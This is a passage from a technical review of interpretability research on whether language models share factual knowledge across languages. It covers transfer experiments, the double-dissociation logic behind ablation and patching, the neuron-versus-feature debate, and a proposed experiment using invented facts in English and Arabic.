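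Blum and colleagues looked for a similar link in four open models with 3 to 7 billion parameters. The more tokens a language shared with English, the more consistent the model's answers were between that language and English, with an average correlation of 0.69. Languages that share many tokens with English also tend to be well represented in training text, so the correlation can't isolate the effect of shared tokens.

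### Removing facts from Persian text

Results from invented facts and languages may not hold for real ones. In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026) took a 572-million-parameter model trained on English and continued training it on about 60 billion tokens of Persian, from which they had removed selected facts. They mixed in some English so that the model wouldn't forget what it had learned.

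Their dataset, SIFT, contains 500 fact triples from 20 relations. Of these, 386 have subjects known around the world, and 114 have subjects rooted in the Persian-speaking world. For each fact, the model had to choose among five possible objects, so random guessing would be right 20 percent of the time. The *hard* wrong options resemble the right one. For example, if the question is about an Iranian's birthplace, they are other large Iranian cities. The *random* wrong options come from other facts with the same relation.

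The team removed facts at several levels. In the mildest version, they deleted only sentences that contained both the fact's subject and its object, such as "Einstein" and "Princeton". In a stricter version, they deleted every sentence that mentioned the subject. In a third, they replaced those sentences with neutral ones that kept the subject's name. As a control, they deleted a similar amount of text but kept every sentence about the 500 facts. The table gives the results with hard options.

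| Persian training text | Accuracy in Persian (%) | Accuracy on facts right in English (%) | Accuracy on facts wrong in English (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| none (English-only model) | 26.0 | 27.5 | 24.1 |
| complete | 46.6 | 59.7 | 32.1 |
| other sentences removed (control) | 47.2 | 61.6 | 30.1 |
| sentences with subject and object removed | 40.0 | 48.9 | 30.1 |
| all sentences with the subject removed | 32.4 | 39.9 | 24.4 |
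| subject kept in neutral sentences | 28.0 | 35.6 | 19.7 |

Removing only the sentences that state a fact left much of it recoverable. The team suspects that the model learned the connection from neighbouring sentences, such as when one names Einstein and the next mentions Princeton. Researchers who filtered the training text only sentence by sentence would have mistaken this for transfer between languages.

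With every mention of the subject removed, the model was right in Persian on 39.9 percent of the facts it got right in English. The model trained only on English scored 27.5 percent on the same measure. The 12.4-point difference is about a sixth of the gap between 27.5 percent and a perfect score. With random options, the first model's score was 49.9 percent, so easy wrong answers make transfer look better than it is.

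General facts transferred at 41.5 percent and Persian-related ones at 25.0 percent, compared with 27.4 and 29.2 percent for the English-only model. The Persian-related rate was no higher than the English-only model's, but this is weak evidence on whether culture blocks transfer, because the model had so little English knowledge of these facts to carry over. It answered only 21.1 percent of them correctly in English, about what guessing would give, so the 25.0 percent figure is based on about 24 facts, most of which the model probably didn't know in English either. Half of the Persian-related subjects appeared fewer than about 284 times in the English text, while the median for general subjects was 196,000.

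Frequency in English also mattered for the facts overall. Subjects with fewer than 1,000 English mentions stayed near the floor, while those with 100,000 to 10 million reached 46 to 51 percent. The model trained on the complete Persian text reached 82 percent on subjects with more than a million English mentions, so even very frequent mentions in English were a poor substitute for reading about a subject in Persian.

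The team had removed every mention of Einstein from the Persian training text, so to answer a question about him, the model had to work out from the Persian letters who he was. A wrong answer could mean that it failed to recognize the name, even if the fact itself was available. The neutral sentences don't rule this out, because a sentence that is true of any person doesn't reveal which person the Persian spelling refers to. These sentences lowered accuracy in the main test but raised it slightly when the team phrased the prompts as questions.

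### Names, size and mixed text

The three experiments disagree most where the names differ. The next table sets them side by side.

| | Gaber and colleagues | Blum and colleagues | Oji and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | invented | invented | real |
| Names in the two languages | different tokens | same tokens | different scripts |
| Usual model size | 360 million and 7 billion | about 2 million | 572 million |
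| Facts stated in both languages | some, in controlled numbers | 0–30% | none of the tested facts, in the strictest version |
| Transfer | close to none for ordinary Arabic | 40–100% accuracy | modest, mainly for well-known subjects |

The last row mixes different measures. A model that transfers nothing scores about 0 on the first, but lucky guesses raise its score on the others. Even so, the smallest models transferred best, and only their languages had identical names. This supports the earlier suggestion that many failures between scripts begin with the name.

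One result points the other way, from when Gaber and colleagues repeated their test with invented people who had common first and last names. The model had more opportunity to connect the English and Arabic spellings of these names, because they occur often in ordinary text, but the score was only 1.3 percent. The test was noisy, because the model could already answer about 60 percent of the questions without having seen the facts.

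These teams' models have at most 7 billion parameters, and each learned only two languages. Experiments that add facts to already trained multilingual models give much higher figures. In *LiveCLKTBench*, Guo, Tsai and colleagues (2025) continued training six open models on documents about films, music and sports events from 2025, well after the models' original training text ended. Each model learned from the documents in one of five languages and answered four-choice questions in the others. When a model answered a question correctly in the language of the documents, it also answered it correctly in another language 57 to 75 percent of the time.

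Guessing explains some of that, since a model can answer correctly in both languages when the question's wording hints at the answer. But these figures differ greatly from those for models trained from scratch, and the account by Blum and colleagues offers a possible reason. A finished model has already merged many of its representations, so a new fact may be available in several languages from the start. *Assessing Cross-lingual Knowledge Conductivity in LLMs* (2026) proposes a similar test with invented people. It trains the model in one language until it reaches a set accuracy there, which helps to separate poor transfer from a failure to learn the facts.

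Leading models differ from the small ones in ways that should make transfer more likely. Their training data includes translations, bilingual pages and Arabic articles that give a name in Latin letters, whereas Gaber and colleagues deliberately kept translated documents apart. They also learn many languages at once, which may matter more than size. Howe and Wingate rewarded a small model for giving matching passages similar vectors. This removed more than 80 percent of the disadvantage of separate learning with six or eight copies of English, but none of it with two. A model with fifty languages may therefore gain more from merging them than a bilingual model would.

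Size alone is a weaker reason to think a model shares facts between languages, because going from 360 million to 7 billion parameters didn't improve transfer between the two copies of English. Good answers from a leading model don't prove that it shares facts either, because it may have reached them by reasoning in another language, as Diskind and colleagues had models do.

### Facts that appear in many languages

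These results are compatible with the patching experiments, in which an English request worked on a Spanish subject. Those experiments used facts such as the capital of France, which appear often in the training data for each of a model's main languages. A model can recall such facts by a shared mechanism and still be unable to use a new fact outside the language in which it learned it.

The imaginary model with two tables of facts behaves in this way. A model with a single table can do so too, if it looks facts up under an internal vector for the subject instead of the name's spelling:

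$$k = e_p(s), \qquad c = f(k, r)$$

Here $e_p$ turns a name $s$ in language $p$ into the vector $k$, and the lookup $f$ is the same for every language. After training on enough text in both languages, the model maps "France" and "Francia" to nearly the same $k$, so it can recall everything it knows about the country in either language. For an invented name, the model has learned only the English $e_p$, so a question with the name in Arabic script produces the wrong $k$, and the lookup fails even though the entry exists.

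The second model fits the high transfer between the artificial languages, where each person's name was the same in both languages. It would also explain why edits made in English had little effect in Urdu, since the subject's key in Urdu was almost unrelated to the English one. The poor result for people with common names fits the first model better.

A language model may learn a new fact in one language about a subject it already knows in both. The fact should then be available in the other language at once if the model has a single table, but not if it has two. The sports questions in *LiveCLKTBench* come close to this case, because they ask about new matches between established teams such as the Los Angeles Dodgers and the Toronto Blue Jays. They transferred worse than questions about films or music in every model that Guo and colleagues tested, at 47 to 64 percent. But to recall a final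 score, the model has to identify the particular match and its date as well as the teams.

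## What an experiment would have to show

The shared-store, pivot and language-by-language views predict many of the same results, so a decisive experiment has to test the few where they differ. It also has to show that recall and output language depend on different parts of the model. Neuropsychologists test such claims with a *double dissociation*, a term that Hans-Lukas Teuber introduced in 1955. *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited* gives the standard example, in which damage to Broca's area impairs speech production and damage to Wernicke's area impairs speech comprehension. If each kind of damage impairs a different ability and spares the other, the two abilities are at least partly independent.

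An experiment would have to find one intervention that changes a language model's output language without affecting its recall of facts, and another that removes the facts without changing the language. Either result alone is weak evidence. For example, if recall is more fragile than the choice of language, almost any damage could erase facts while the model kept answering in Spanish. This difference in fragility can't explain an intervention that changes the language but leaves the facts intact.

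### Two interventions and two scores

Suppose a model answers 1,000 factual questions in Spanish. An experimenter removes the components that seem to set the output language, puts them back, and then removes the components that seem to carry the facts. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Components removed (invented numbers) | Answers in Spanish (%) | Right fact, in any language (%) |
|---|---|---|
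| none | 98 | 80 |
| random | 97 | 78 |
| language | 10 | 77 |
| facts | 96 | 12 |

Compared with removing random components, removing the language components lowers the Spanish score by 87 points and factual accuracy by 1 point. Removing the fact components lowers the Spanish score by 1 point and accuracy by 66 points. This is a double dissociation, since each removal greatly reduces one score and barely changes the other. The accuracy score has to accept "Paris" as well as "París", as the one used by Rahmati and colleagues did. Otherwise, correct answers in English would be marked wrong, and removing the language components would seem to remove the facts too.

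Each half of a double dissociation needs its own test. In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) looked for a double dissociation between Chinese and English in 17 models with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters. Removing the neurons that mattered most for Chinese harmed Chinese text more than English text in every model. Removing those that mattered most for English harmed English significantly more than Chinese in only five models, and in Llama 3.1 70B it harmed Chinese more. The usual statistical test adds the two differences, and the Chinese effect was large enough to make the sum positive in all 17 models, even where the English half failed.

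The result also depended on how the team chose the neurons. The team first ranked neurons by their estimated effect on the model's predictions. When it instead ranked them by how strongly they activate in each language, the English half of the result held in seven of nine models, and the Chinese half failed in two. An experimenter who tries only one ranking could therefore report a pattern that another ranking would reverse.

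Even a clean double dissociation doesn't prove that the two abilities use entirely separate components. *Systemic neuropsychology* cites work showing that the pattern can arise in distributed networks without separate modules. For example, 100 neurons might all serve both language and facts. Half contribute 0.8 units to language and 0.2 to facts, and the other half do the reverse, so each ability receives 50 units. Removing the neurons that favor language leaves 10 units for language and 40 for facts. If each ability needs 30 units to work, the model loses its Spanish but still recalls facts, even though every neuron served both. Removing components in small steps would help reveal this overlap, because the supposedly spared ability would also weaken before it failed.

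The pattern in the table wouldn't show which of the three views is right either. The imaginary model with two tables of facts could produce it, because its Spanish table and its language setting can occupy different neurons. To test shared storage, the experimenter has to find the components the model uses to recall a fact in one language, then check whether removing them affects its recall of that fact in another.

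### What the usual methods can establish

The logit lens is useful for finding layers worth testing, but it favours content that the output vocabulary has a word for, is unreliable in early layers, and can't show that later layers use what it finds. Trained classifiers can't show this either. Wu and colleagues could estimate the latitude and longitude of cities from the internal vectors of all 17 models, but this doesn't show that the models use such coordinates to answer questions.

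Information can also be easy to read without having components of its own. In *Decodable But Not Detachable*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026) trained classifiers that identified the academic area of a question, such as biomedicine or the humanities, with over 85 percent accuracy. But none of the roughly 939,000 neurons they examined in three models had more than 60 percent of its activation in any one of four such areas. Removing the neurons with the largest share of their activation in one area harmed performance in that area at most 2.4 times as much as in the others.

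Languages gave a very different result. The team compared English, Spanish, Chinese and computer code, and removed the 2 percent of neurons most strongly associated with each. In Mistral 7B, removing the Chinese neurons raised the prediction error on Chinese text by 8.58 nats per token more than removing random neurons did, which means the typical probability of the correct next token fell by a factor of about 5,000. On English text, it fell by a factor of 1.01. So a model can have neurons that matter almost only for one language, although this test measured text prediction, not recall.

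Activation patching goes further than reading a vector, because it shows that later layers respond to what the experimenter copied. Hanna and colleagues prefer it to setting activations to zero, since the copied values come from a real run. But combining those values with the rest of the receiving run may create a state that never occurs in normal use, for example when an English vector is copied to the last token of a Spanish prompt. A successful patch shows that later layers can use the vector, but not that the model would ordinarily build one like it. A failed patch may only mean that the vector is incompatible with the rest of the receiving run.

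Steering has a similar limit. It can show that adding a direction is enough to change the output, but not that the model itself uses that direction. Its results also depend heavily on the strength of the intervention. In the Qwen3 models that Wu and colleagues tested, vectors at the same nominal strength had between 12 and 27 percent of the length of the residual stream. They therefore adjusted the strength to the vector $h$ already in the model:

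$$h' = h + c\,\lVert h \rVert\,\frac{d}{\lVert d \rVert}$$

Here $d$ is the steering direction, and $c$ sets the size of the change relative to $h$. Steering seemed to work better in larger models, but the trend disappeared when the team corrected the units, the score, or the choice of layer and strength. The comparison of early and late layers in *CLaS-Bench* needs the same adjustment.

The audit also sets a stricter standard for success. A direction for Paris has to favour Paris over Tokyo, a direction for Tokyo has to favour Tokyo over Paris, and random directions must favour neither. The experimenter chooses the layer and strength using some concepts, then tests those choices on others. Likewise, a Spanish direction should favour Spanish over French, not just make the model stop using English.

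Ablation, the removal of components, tests whether a model needs them but can't show that they are sufficient on their own. To test that, Hanna and colleagues recommend also switching off everything else and seeing whether the selected components can still do the task. Replacing activations with their averages disturbs the model less than setting them to zero, but it can still produce unusual states. Ablation can also miss components that the model uses, because another route may compensate for their loss. Hochman and colleagues found such backups for most of the facts they studied.

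A fact that disappears from a model's answers may still be in its weights. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, examined models trained to forget hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. Most of the methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. An experimenter who removes the components thought to store a fact should therefore try to bring the fact back with reworded questions and worked examples. Knowledge editing can also mislead an experimenter about where a fact is stored, since the 2023 finding by Hase and colleagues implies that an edit can work well somewhere else in the model.

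### Neurons or learned features

Ablation also requires choosing a unit to remove. If neurons mix unrelated concepts, as the theory of *superposition* holds, removing a neuron for Paris could damage something that has nothing to do with Paris. This is the main argument for removing learned features instead of neurons.

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire disputed the theory in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, arguing that researchers had misread the evidence for it. One famous neuron in an early image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes a report in MIT Technology Review, he now thinks the neuron responds to a V shape common to both. He estimates that about 90 percent of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately.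 He says the figure depends on what counts as one job, for example whether similar idioms in two languages count together.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion paper by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), reports that switching off the weakest 92.2 percent of expert-neuron activations in a mixture-of-experts model raised its loss by only 2.9 percent. Most neurons had a single role or one that clearly dominated.

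Shone and Dunlap (2026) reached a related conclusion at Anthropic in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* by looking at what neurons add to the residual stream as well as what activates them. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1 percent of the time or less. For example, one neuron in Llama 3.1 8B promotes "John" in answers about two unrelated subjects, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel.

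Other researchers doubt that neurons are as easy to work with as this suggests. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) repeated the test by Tigges and colleagues on 23 models, allowing the same 2.9 percent rise in loss. From the smallest to the largest Gemma 3 model, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9 to 21.5 percent. But the number needed rose from about 14,000 to 286,000, so an experimenter has far more neurons to search in a large model.

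Even a neuron with one clear function may be unsuitable for testing whether facts are separate from language. A neuron that promotes "París" only in Spanish text would be easy to describe, but it would tie the fact to the language. Removing the "John" neuron could damage recall of facts about software and about the Bible, although the neuron may store neither kind of fact and only help write the name. Learned features can also tie a concept to a language, as the language-specific features for "large" in Claude 3.5 Haiku do. And because learned features only approximate the model, removing one leaves in place whatever the approximation missed.

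Neurons are a better starting point than features because they are part of the model itself. Removing one neuron will seldom be enough, since Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. A result that holds for both neurons and features would be more convincing than a result for either alone.

### A decisive design

The experiment needs facts with a known history, so it has to invent them. The answers should be ordinary words such as "heron", because the model can already write these in both languages. With English and Arabic, it could work as follows:

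1. Invent 6,000 countries, companies and people. Write their names in Latin letters in English and in Arabic script in Arabic, so that the two versions share no tokens. Teach the model a few things about each subject in both languages, including that the two spellings name the same subject, and check that it can translate the names.
2. Teach it one more fact about each subject, such as that the national animal of Velmora is the heron. Choose at random 2,000 facts to teach only in English, 2,000 to teach only in Arabic and 2,000 to teach in both, in separate documents.
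3. Ask about every fact in both languages, with several wordings and repeated attempts. Record the output language, and count a right answer in any language. Keep the failed items.
4. With half of the wordings, find the components that set each output language and the components that carry each fact. Search for the fact components once in English runs and once in Arabic runs. Also find the components that promote the English answer word in the middle layers of Arabic runs.
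5. Remove each set while the model answers the other wordings. As controls, remove random components that match the set in number, layer and typical activation, and the components found for a different fact.
6. Repeat the removals with learned features, and with average activations in place of zeros.

The next table shows what each view predicts for Arabic questions. The numbers are again invented and give the percentage of questions answered correctly, whatever language the answer is in.

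| Arabic questions (invented numbers) | Shared store | Literal pivot | Language by language |
|---|---|---|---|
| taught only in English, nothing removed | 75 | 75 | 5 |
| taught in both, nothing removed | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| taught in both, fact components from English runs removed | 12 | 12 | 76 |
| taught in both, English answer word removed | 76 | 15 | 76 |
| taught in both, Arabic output components removed | 77 | 77 | 15 to 77 |

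Removing the fact components found in English distinguishes the language-by-language view from the other two. Removing the English answer word distinguishes a literal pivot from a shared store, because the Arabic answer depends on that word only if the model uses a pivot. Removing the Arabic output components distinguishes the views less clearly, because a model with separate stores could keep or lose the fact, depending on whether its Arabic store lies outside those components or is bound up with them.

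Real results would probably fall between these extremes. Suppose that removing the English fact components lowers accuracy in Arabic from 80 to 45 percent. The model might use the same components in both languages for about half of its facts and separate ones for the rest, or the two languages might share some of the components for every fact. Results for individual facts could distinguish these cases. In the first, the model would lose some correct answers entirely, while others stayed as probable as before. Nearly all correct answers would become somewhat less probable in the second.

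Several checks would guard against misreading the table. If the model can no longer name Velmora's largest river either, the experimenter has removed its ability to recognize the name "Velmora". If it can't answer "heron" even when the prompt includes a passage about Velmora's national animal, it has lost the ability to read the passage or write the word. If it can still give the fact in Arabic, it should do worse when the English question is reworded. Otherwise the model has several ways to retrieve the fact, none of which depend on language.

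The failed items matter because separate storage would produce many of them. Fierro and colleagues had to leave them out because ablation can't lower the score on a question the model already gets wrong. But the experimenter can first try to repair the answer with a general recall vector, like the one in *Paths Not Taken*, and then remove the components found in English. If the repaired Arabic answer disappears, it depended on the same components as the English one.

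The groups need to be large. If accuracy is near 50 percent, a comparison of two groups of 200 facts each has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points at the usual 95 percent confidence level. With 2,000 facts in each group, the margin is about 3 points, which would be small enough to detect the modest transfer that Oji and colleagues measured in Persian.

### The parts that exist and the parts that don't

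Researchers have carried out many of these steps separately. Gaber and colleagues controlled how models learned invented facts, but they didn't look for the components that carried those facts. Bandarkar and colleagues removed such components and used a suitable control, but they didn't know how their models had learned the facts, and they didn't measure the output language.

Armstrong and colleagues come closest to the language half of the design. They tested their models on mathematical word problems in English as well as on text prediction. Removing the Spanish neurons lowered accuracy on the word problems by 0 to 4 percentage points more than removing random neurons did. This is weak evidence about recall, because a model answering in English may not need its Spanish neurons. A more informative test would use factual questions in Spanish and accept right answers in any language.

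Removing neurons selective for one language did almost no damage to the model's other languages on average. This doesn't rule out an English pivot, because pivot neurons would also be active on Spanish text and so wouldn't count as selective for English. The design above avoids this problem by choosing neurons for their effect on the English answer word.

Two studies removed more than one kind of component. *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) set to zero either the parameters important for English, Chinese and French alike or those important for only one of them. It selected the parameters using ordinary text, so the shared set could contain grammar or general knowledge as well as particular facts. *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2025) came closer to the proposed test by removing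 language neurons, culture neurons and random neurons. Culture neurons that weren't also language neurons accounted for about 76 percent of the damage from removing all the culture neurons. This suggests that much cultural knowledge is separate from language processing, but the study measured damage by perplexity, which also reflects vocabulary and style.

None of these studies removed both fact and language components and then accepted correct answers in any language. None removed a fact's English components from a model that had learned the same fact separately in Arabic. None tested the pivot directly by removing the English answer word from an Arabic run.
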